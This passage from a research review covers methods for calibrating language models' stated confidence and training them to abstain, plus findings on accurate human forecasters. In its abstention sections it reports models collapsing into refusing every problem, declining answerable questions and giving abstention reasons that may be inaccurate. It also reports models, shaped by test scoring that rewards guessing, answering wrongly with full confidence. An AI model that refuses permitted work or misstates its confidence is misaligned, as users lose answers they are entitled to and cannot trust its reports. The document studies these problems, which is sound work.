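| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unseen datasets it halved the untrained model's error, but the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy, 21 percentage points on average, is still large. When asked a SimpleQA question about who won the 2018 Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, the correctness-trained model named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but its output noted that the name did not belong to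 a well-known figure in the field and stated 25% confidence. The lower confidence is a clear improvement, though 25% is still high given the doubt expressed in the same output.

Most of the gain came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When the correctness-trained model wrote an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. This agrees with Yoon's finding that reasoning about confidence matters less than reasoning about the question.

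The gain varied with the model and the subject. On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 with OLMo 2, against 0.38 for correctness training, but with the newer Qwen3-8B the gap was smaller, at 0.23 against 0.36. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, RLCR and the separate classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics tests, but the classifier had a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. Brief fine-tuning on 500 written analyses before RLCR raised its AUROC to 0.78 as well. The fine-tuning also cut accuracy on unseen subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, mostly because the model had learned to put numbers in the answer field for non-mathematical questions. Adding one line to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

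RLCR's confidence was also not fully consistent. If a question has only one correct answer, a model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. Over repeated attempts at HotpotQA questions, RLCR's totals were close to 100%. On unseen datasets they often exceeded 100%, though by less than the correctness-trained model's totals did.

### Training confidence without a reward

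In RLCR, the model states its confidence as a number, then receives a single reward for it. The reward shows how good that number was, but not whether a slightly higher one would have been better. Two other methods train confidence more directly. *RL-ARC* (2026) stays closer to RLCR but also has the model state a confidence during its reasoning.

Yeom and colleagues' EpiCaR, the simpler of the two direct methods, uses ordinary fine-tuning. The model attempts each mathematics problem several times, and a program checks the answers. The correct solutions become training examples for solving problems. All the solutions, right and wrong, become examples for a second task, in which the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is correct. Yeom and colleagues mix the two sets, fine-tune the model and repeat the cycle three times. They take the model's confidence from the relative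 probability of "yes" and "no", as Kapoor and colleagues did.

With Qwen3-8B, EpiCaR raised accuracy on the MATH dataset from 45.9% to 49.8%, about the same as STaR. ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.131, and AUROC rose from 0.727 to 0.797, whereas STaR lowered AUROC slightly. Results were worse in the smallest models. A Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters solved only about 3% of the problems, which gave it few correct solutions to learn from, and its ECE rose from 0.841 to 0.871.

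*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* introduces CREDO, which keeps reinforcement learning for the answers but removes it from the confidence score. The researchers add two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has written its answer and analysis, they compute

confidence = P(high) ÷ [P(high) + P(low)].

This number depends smoothly on the model's weights, so they can train it by regression, adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the squared error. They also count attempts more heavily when the outcome differed most from the model's confidence, on the grounds that the model has more to learn from a confident mistake than from an expected one. The number can take any value because a program computes it from probabilities, while written numbers tend to cluster on a few values.

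The researchers ran RLCR and CREDO on the same model, Qwen3-8B, and the same mathematics problems. The table gives results from one training run of each method. The "added head" is a small component that learns to predict whether an answer is correct but does not affect how the model learns to answer.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 | 0.179 |
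| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 | 0.181 |
| Correctness only, plus added head | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 | 0.111 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.088 |

RLCR helped much less here than in Damani's experiments, barely improving calibration and losing some accuracy. It did better on programming problems, where its average ECE over three runs was 0.075, compared with 0.182 for correctness training. CREDO had the best result in every column, but the added head was nearly as well calibrated. Most of CREDO's advantage over RLCR in mathematics may therefore come from training confidence by regression, which developers could do without changing how they train the answers. On programming problems the added head was further behind, with an ECE of 0.125 compared with CREDO's 0.052.

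Unlike RLCR, EpiCaR and CREDO train an internal confidence signal, which a user sees only if software reads the token probabilities and displays the result. In one test, the researchers kept CREDO's regression but took the confidence from the probabilities of the digits in a written number. ECE rose from 0.094 to 0.251, which suggests that it is easier to train a good internal signal than a good written one.

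### Words instead of numbers

People express doubt with words such as "probably" more often than with percentages. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose words that match how much their answers vary. They sampled ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 trivia questions and, for each answer, measured the share of the others that were consistent with it. They matched this share to a phrase, using research on how people interpret such phrases. For example, a share between 55% and 70% became "likely", and one above 90% became "certain". A second model worked the phrase into the answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on these reworded answers.

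They scored the match between wording and consistency on a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 before training and 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. After training it scored 0.78, and it scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

This method needs no answer key, so it can be used on questions that nobody has checked. For the same reason, it cannot make a model calibrated. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times learns to call it certain. The wording is *faithful*, meaning it reflects the model's own distribution of answers, but it is only as accurate as that distribution. The replies can also be odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model answered that it was unlikely to have been Bryan Elsley. That reply reflects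 the model's scattered guesses, but a plain "I don't know" would serve most users better.

### Average difficulty or the model's own limits?

A model could be well calibrated without being able to tell which of its answers are more likely to be right, as forecaster A was in the ten-question example. If it is right on 60% of the questions in a dataset, it can simply state 60% confidence every time. Lower calibration error after training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what it does and doesn't know.

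One of EpiCaR's most striking results came mostly from the model learning that it usually fails. On MATH, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reduced ECE from 0.376 to 0.108 and the Brier score from 0.216 to 0.097. But the model solved only 8.6% of the problems, and stating 8.6% confidence on every one would have given a better Brier score, 0.086 × 0.914 ≈ 0.079. AUROC rose only from 0.555 to 0.568.

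Two tests can distinguish this from better self-knowledge. One is AUROC within a single dataset, since a model that states the same number every time gets 0.5. The other is testing on new datasets, where an average learned from the training questions will usually be wrong. The table shows both results for the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA. The last column is the Brier score the model would get by always stating its exact accuracy on that dataset.

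| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
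| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The AUROC column is evidence against the simple form of the objection. On four of the six unseen datasets, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as it did on HotpotQA, which would be impossible if the model stated the same average confidence for every question. On graduate science, its confidence did little better than chance.

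The Brier scores are less encouraging. RLCR beat the constant forecaster on only one unseen dataset, TriviaQA, although the comparison is demanding because the constant forecaster is given the accuracy on each dataset in advance and the model is not. The model's confidence was much too low on CommonsenseQA, where it was nearly always right, and much too high on SimpleQA, where it was nearly always wrong. Its confidence did adjust to the dataset, since the accuracy and ECE imply an average of at least 61% on CommonsenseQA and at most 46% on SimpleQA. But its confidence varied much less than its accuracy, as one would expect if it had partly learned the average difficulty of its training questions.

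A low ECE on a new dataset can also be a coincidence. The correctness-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, much better than RLCR's 0.30, only because it stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer and the questions happened to be easy.

EpiCaR shows the same split between discrimination and calibration. Training Qwen3-8B on MATH raised its AUROC on the easier GSM8K from 0.654 to 0.722 but also raised its ECE from 0.215 to 0.364. Yeom and colleagues point out that their training teaches a model to tell right solutions from wrong ones and does not directly fit the probabilities to its accuracy. CREDO does fit them directly and had less trouble with new subjects. After training on programming, it had an ECE of 0.117 on mathematics, compared with 0.170 for RLCR and 0.335 for correctness training. This is an easier test than moving from mathematics to obscure facts, however, because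 a program can check answers in both programming and mathematics.

A harder form of the objection is that stated confidence, like a probe's predictions, may reflect cues in the prompt or how difficult a question is for anyone, rather than the model's own abilities. RLCR's AUROC was 0.80 on questions like those in its training set, two-thirds of which lacked a necessary paragraph, and 0.69 when both necessary paragraphs were always present. The first figure is probably higher partly because the model noticed when a paragraph was missing, which any careful reader could do. To isolate self-knowledge, researchers would need to compare different models' successes, as Kadavath and colleagues did with P(IK).

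## How are models trained to decline when they do not know?

When a model states its confidence, the reader can decide whether 40% is good enough to act on, but a model that abstains makes that decision itself. Models have internal signals that influence whether they decline, but they also need a rule for when a signal is too weak to justify an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models encourage the wrong rule, which is to guess every time.

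### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model is pretrained on error-free text that mentions Einstein's birthday many times, some people's birthdays once, and most people's never. No pattern links a name to a date, so the model cannot work out the birthdays it has not seen. But the text is full of sentences that state birthdays, and a model that imitates it will write such sentences about unfamiliar people too. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a pretrained model whose probabilities match the statistics of its training text must have an error rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share matters because it estimates how often the model will face a fact it has never seen.

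Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Most tests discourage this because they score answers the way reasoning training usually does, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure, and developers who select models by score will tend to choose the one that guesses.

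Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which another model grades replies on a ten-point scale. Even there, an abstention might get 3 or 4 points for failing to help the user, while a reply with factual errors might get 5 or 6.

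Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions, wrong on 20.8%, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%, so it had the higher accuracy despite making almost four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right on 21.8% and o4-mini on 20.2%, which shows that GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it declined more questions, not because it had less knowledge.

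### When is an answer worth the risk?

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, the expected score of answering is

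p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)
= (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that maximizes its score will answer above the threshold and abstain below it. The table shows what happens to a model that is 60% likely to be right.

| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | Expected score of answering at p = 0.6 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
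| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Ordinary accuracy is the case t = 0. Test designers can get the same behavior without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a mistake. At t = 0.75, a model whose answer has probability p = 0.6 of being correct earns 0.6 points on average by answering and 0.75 by abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues call a model *behaviorally calibrated* if it follows this rule at every threshold. The model does not have to state a probability, and testers can check its calibration by varying t and counting right answers, errors and abstentions. They also argue that the test should state the threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one may each be best for some unstated purpose, and the test cannot rank them fairly.

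### Does the scoring explain the guessing?

The argument shows how a model that maximized its test score would behave, but not that test scores cause real models to guess. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor. The link between scoring and guessing is stronger in reasoning training, where the reward trains the model directly.

Kalai and colleagues tested part of their argument on four leading models of early 2026, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple remedy for hallucination, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The table shows accuracy on the standard test and the score when the question stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

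| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with remedy | Score with stated penalty | Score with stated penalty and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The remedy reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When scoring included a penalty for errors, the remedy improved every score. This supports the claim that scoring can discourage developers from making models more reliable.

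The same experiment shows the limits of better scoring. The models usually abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Telling a model the rule is therefore not enough if the model overestimates its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues could reply that years of training under the old scoring caused this overconfidence, but the experiment cannot test that.

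They acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold with their questions, so a useful model has to infer that an invented acronym does little harm while a wrong capacity limit for an elevator could do a great deal. A score with only three outcomes also leaves out the many replies between an answer and a refusal, such as a vaguer answer or a request for more detail.

### From labels to a three-way reward

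Early methods trained models on examples of abstention. R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. For a comparison in *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of R-Tuning that sampled 256 answers to each training question and made "I don't know" the target answer if all were wrong.

Their own method, TruthRL, needs no such labels. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a mistake, which is the threshold rule with t = 0.5. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only a wrong answer and an abstention, a two-way reward that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer scores them equally, so the model learns nothing from them. Under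 the three-way reward, the abstention scores higher and becomes more likely. If the group instead contains a correct answer and an abstention, the abstention scores below the average and becomes less likely. Whether the model learns to decline a question therefore depends on whether its own sampled answers are right or wrong.

The table shows results for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over four sets of factual questions that it had to answer from memory. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

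| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

Models trained with R-Tuning and TruthRL declined to answer almost equally often. When the R-Tuning model did answer, it was no more reliable than the untrained model, partly because fine-tuning had lowered its accuracy. TruthRL kept nearly all of the untrained model's right answers and removed more than half of its wrong ones. The two-way reward produced the most right answers, but the model trained with it never declined.

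Wei and colleagues rank methods by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the same quantity their reward trains models to increase. A model that always declines scores zero. Both models they trained with TruthRL scored slightly below zero on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, with or without retrieved documents. By this measure, the models still guessed too often on hard questions.

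The reward for abstaining need not be zero. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward and found that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Training for stakes that change

Training with a single reward teaches a model one confidence threshold for answering, but a pharmacist and a quiz player need different thresholds. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried the most direct solution. They put a random threshold t in each mathematics problem, stated the scoring rule, and rewarded the model by that rule. This approach failed in a preliminary run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model declined more often overall, but its decisions depended little on the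 threshold, and it declined problems even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

They then took the threshold out of the prompt. The model states a confidence q with its answer, and a program withholds the answer whenever q is below t. For training, they average the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They rescale it so that a correct answer earns 1, a mistake −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. The program releases the answer at every threshold up to q and withholds it above q, where abstaining earns an average total of q − q². A correct answer therefore earns

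q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²,

and a wrong one earns

−q + (q − q²) = −q².

These are exactly the rewards in RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to the reward for correctness. Training a model to state honest probabilities is the same task as training it to abstain well at every threshold, provided all thresholds count equally. If extreme thresholds count more, the same averaging produces a logarithmic score with a capped penalty.

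Wu and colleagues tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 39.5%, against 36.1% for a model trained only on correctness, and the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.79 to 0.90. GPT-5 solved 68.0% of the problems, but its AUROC was only 0.71 when the researchers asked it to state its confidence. With a threshold of 50%, the trained Qwen model either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer on 78% of problems, compared with 60.5% if it had declined them all.

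The skill transferred less well to SimpleQA. Training on mathematics raised the model's AUROC there from 0.56 to 0.70, so its confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the model knew only 5.8% of the answers, and at the 50% threshold it made the right choice about whether to answer on 54% of questions. Declining every question would have been right 94% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can learn calibration separately from factual knowledge. The evidence supports this for ranking answers, but the model was still far too confident about facts it did not know.

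### When training collapses into constant refusal

Rewarding abstention can also teach a model to abstain every time. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value c for a safe fallback, such as abstaining or undoing one's changes. This is again the threshold rule, with c as the threshold. With c = 0.4 and a standard training algorithm, a small Qwen3 model learned to decline every mathematics problem in its training set. In a maze task, the same algorithm taught the model to always use the fallback at every tested c of 0.3 or more, while at c = 0.1 the model stopped using it.

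The collapse happens because the model learns only from what it tries. Suppose it solves 15% of problems early in training. Attempts earn 0.15 on average and abstentions earn 0.4, so training makes the model abstain more on all problems, including ones it could have learned to solve. Once it declines almost every problem, it has almost no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal that would correct this shrinks in proportion to how often the model still attempts problems. TruthRL avoided collapse with a similar reward, so the risk depends on the model and the task.

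Their solution, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that has almost stopped succeeding still gets a strong push to try. As a side effect of the change, the best policy sometimes tries problems that the threshold rule would skip. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem when it tries, the best policy is to always try when p is at least c, and otherwise to try with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). At c = 0.8 and p = 0.6, the model should try half the time instead of never. In practice, training is stricter on the hardest problems, because when no sampled attempt succeeds, only the second term has an effect, and it favors abstaining.

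Arora and colleagues trained one model for five levels of caution, each with its own value of c and its own instruction. At c = 0.8, the instruction was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave wrong answers to 79.1% of problems at its least cautious setting and 8.9% at its most cautious, while the share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. That is a very good trade-off, but at most two-thirds of the answers it gave at the most cautious setting can have been right, which is less than a strict 80% threshold would require. At equal error rates, GracefulRL also solved more problems than RLCR with a confidence threshold.

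Arora and colleagues succeeded with changing stakes where Wu and colleagues' first attempt failed, but their experiments differed in many ways. Arora and colleagues used five verbal instructions instead of a continuous range of numbers, a different training objective, and at least 1,000 training steps instead of 60. The experiments do not show which difference mattered.

Fallback can matter more in tasks with several steps, where stating confidence in the final answer comes too late. In the game Minesweeper, a player uncovers squares and loses by uncovering a mine. Arora and colleagues counted a game as a fallback if the model avoided every mine but did not finish the board. With c = 0.5, the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model rewarded only for winning won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%, mostly late in the game, when gambling was its only way to earn a reward.

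### Declining part of an answer

A long reply may be mostly right but contain an error. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) train models to leave out only what they are likely to get wrong. They split a model's replies into single statements or reasoning steps, check each against reference information, and either delete the incorrect parts or replace them with "Unsure from Here". An adjustable threshold sets how much to remove. They then fine-tune the model on the edited replies.

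HALT increased the share of correct statements by 15% on average across four models and the fields of biography, mathematics, programming and medicine. At its strictest setting, the share for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters rose from 51% to 87%, but the model's replies were only 53% as complete as with ordinary fine-tuning.

Wu and colleagues also applied their method to single steps of a solution, but without checking each step during training. The model states a confidence in every step, and a program combines these into one number and compares it with whether the final answer is right. Multiplying the step confidences can leave the model overconfident in individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which may be a fair estimate for the whole solution even though 80% is too high for its worst step. Using the lowest step confidence instead forces the model to identify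 a weak step. The AUROC for single steps was 0.62 in the untrained model, 0.74 after training with multiplication, and 0.79 after training with the lowest confidence. The interface can then highlight a doubtful step instead of hiding it, which keeps the proof easier to follow.

### Can a prompt do the same work?

Most users cannot retrain a model, but they can tell it the penalty for a mistake. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that requires the model to state its confidence, sets out the scoring, and lists five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." A correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) exceeds 0.4, so the threshold is 70%.

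After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess to find out how many correct answers it had withheld, which a count of errors alone would miss. The table gives results on PopQA, a test that includes many little-known facts. The last column is the share of questions a model could get right that it answered rather than declined.

| Model | Prompt | Answered | Wrong among answered | Correct answers kept |
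|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97.0% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96.3% | 68.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 80.5% |

When simply invited to say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its correct answers, and Llama stopped answering almost entirely. I-CALM was much more selective. All three of its instructions contributed. Without the request for a confidence level, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of questions, and without the payoffs, it answered 76%.

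For GPT-5 mini, a simpler method did slightly better than I-CALM. Keeping the same number of answers, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, left 32.3% wrong, compared with 35.5% for I-CALM. For Llama, this method did worse than I-CALM, leaving 57.1% wrong. Prompting also cannot add knowledge, and half of the answers Llama still gave under I-CALM were wrong.

### How often do current models decline?

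AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models decline questions that cannot be answered, unlike SimpleQA and PopQA, whose questions have answers. It includes questions whose answers nobody knows and questions that leave out necessary information, in fields such as history, medicine, geography and morality. Its main finding, stated in the paper's subtitle, is that "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions". This is compatible with the evidence that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately, because that evidence came from questions with known answers. Rewarding a model only for answers does not teach it to recognize when a question has none.

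Leading models differ in how often they decline answerable questions. In Kalai and colleagues' scores on the standard version of SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each declined fewer than 10% of questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy of the four, at 37%, but it also gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 or Grok 4. It was wrong on about 30% of questions, compared with 44% for GPT-5 and 47% for Grok 4.

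Somewhat newer models show a similar spread on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. The blog Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, with accuracy of about 57% for each. The hallucination rates are presumably shares of the questions a model did not get right, since 57% and 86% add up to more than 100%. If so, GPT-5.5 declined to answer 14% of the questions it did not get right, while Claude Opus 4.7 declined 64%. These figures are secondhand, and all three models have successors, but the results suggest that knowledge and willingness to abstain still vary separately.

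### Judgment or a habit of refusing?

A model can lower its error rate by declining at random, so it is important to compare its accuracy on the questions it declines with its accuracy on those it answers. When researchers told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, it answered almost all of the questions it had previously declined, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points. As a rough estimate, that implies it was right on about 9% of the declined questions, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. The same estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 27%, compared with 55%. Both models therefore tended to decline questions they were more likely to get wrong, though Claude also declined a fair number that it could have answered correctly.

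Evidence that trained abstention carries over to new subjects is weaker. Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on AbstentionBench and scored it by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. The score rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary Qwen3 chat model. But F1 can rise just because a model declines more often. If half of a test's questions were unanswerable, a model that declined every question would score 0.667.

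The reasons a model gives for declining are not strong evidence of judgment either. In Arora and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that it could not recall a technique or had found a mistake in its work, which are good reasons to stop. It also wrote that it could not solve a problem by hand "within the time allowed". Training rewards abstaining, not explaining accurately, so a model could learn phrases that usually precede "I don't know".

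The clearest failure occurs when the stakes change. Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 100, which moves the best confidence threshold for answering from 70% to over 99%. GPT-5 mini hardly reacted, declining 47% of the questions it would have got wrong, compared with 48% before. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points increased this share to 78%, but abstaining was then worth far more than a correct answer, so the model should have declined every question. It seems to respond more to how attractive abstaining sounds than to the balance of gains and losses. GPT-4o showed a similar weakness in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, where it did not apply the stated threshold literally.

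For single answers, software can avoid this problem by comparing the model's stated confidence with the user's threshold, as Wu and colleagues' program does. The software applies the threshold exactly, whatever the stakes, but the results depend on how reliable the stated confidence is. An agent that edits files or runs commands has to make many such decisions before it produces a final answer that software could withhold, so it must learn to stop on its own.

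## What distinguished accurate forecasters in tournaments?

Much of the evidence on the habits of accurate forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, a group of researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California who competed in four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. In their data, accuracy was associated with open-mindedness and, much more strongly, with frequent revision of forecasts.

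### How the tournaments worked

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the tournaments. In 2002 the intelligence community had wrongly judged, with high confidence, that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes IARPA's creation as part of the response to that error. Five university groups each recruited forecasters and submitted daily probabilities. After two years the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four, according to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017).

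Forecasters received 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012, or whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt within a two-month period. They chose which questions to answer and could change a forecast until the question closed. Each forecast counted every day until the forecaster replaced it, and the score for a question was the average of these daily Brier scores, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. Because some questions were easier than others, the researchers compared each person's score with others' on the same question.

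The forecasters were volunteers who had heard about the project through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs or friends. In the first two years, all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they took about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions earned $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy, but leaderboards gave forecasters a reason to compete.

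At the end of each year, the researchers moved the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them *superforecasters*. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that, two years in a row, their results did not slip back toward the average, which they should have done if the winners had mostly been lucky. This does not isolate individual skill, because the winners now also had excellent teammates.

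Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, avoided this problem by leaving out the elite teams. They identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed. On the remaining 174 questions, the two groups still differed by more than half a standard deviation, so early results predicted later ones.

### Traits, circumstances and behaviors

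The same study examined what the better forecasters had in common. It covered 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability.

Mellers and colleagues sorted the possible predictors of accuracy into dispositions, circumstances and behaviors. Dispositions are traits forecasters already had, such as intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Circumstances are the conditions the researchers set, namely training and teamwork. Behaviors are what forecasters did during the tournament, such as how long they deliberated and how many forecasts they made per question.

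The table shows how strongly each predictor correlated with accuracy. A positive number means that people who scored higher on the predictor made better forecasts. The last column comes from *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), which reanalyzed four years of the project's data on up to 515 people who worked alone. For the first three behaviors in the table, the paper tested whether a person's habits on one random half of the questions predicted their accuracy on the other half.

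| Predictor | Group | First two years | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Disposition | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | Disposition | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | Disposition | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | Disposition | – | about 0 |
| Probability training | Circumstance | 0.17 | – |
| Teamwork | Circumstance | 0.30 | – |
| Frequent updating | Behavior | 0.49 | 0.32 |
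| Small updates | Behavior | – | 0.45 |
| Number of questions answered | Behavior | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| Deliberation time | Behavior | 0.30 | – |

Behavior predicted accuracy better than traits or circumstances did. In Mellers and colleagues' data, the best weighted combination of traits had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, compared with 0.34 for the two circumstances and 0.54 for the two behaviors, updating and deliberation time. All of them together reached 0.64. Squaring these correlations shows that traits account for about 10% of the variation in accuracy, circumstances for 12%, behaviors for 29%, and all of them together for 41%. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because the researchers fitted the weights to the same data they used to measure the correlations.

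Open-mindedness predicted accuracy only weakly, and it no longer made a significant difference once a regression included intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts who draw on many ideas ("foxes") were better calibrated than those who explain events with one big idea ("hedgehogs"). This well-known finding failed to replicate, as neither Mellers and colleagues nor Atanasov and Himmelstein found a significant relationship between this trait and accuracy.

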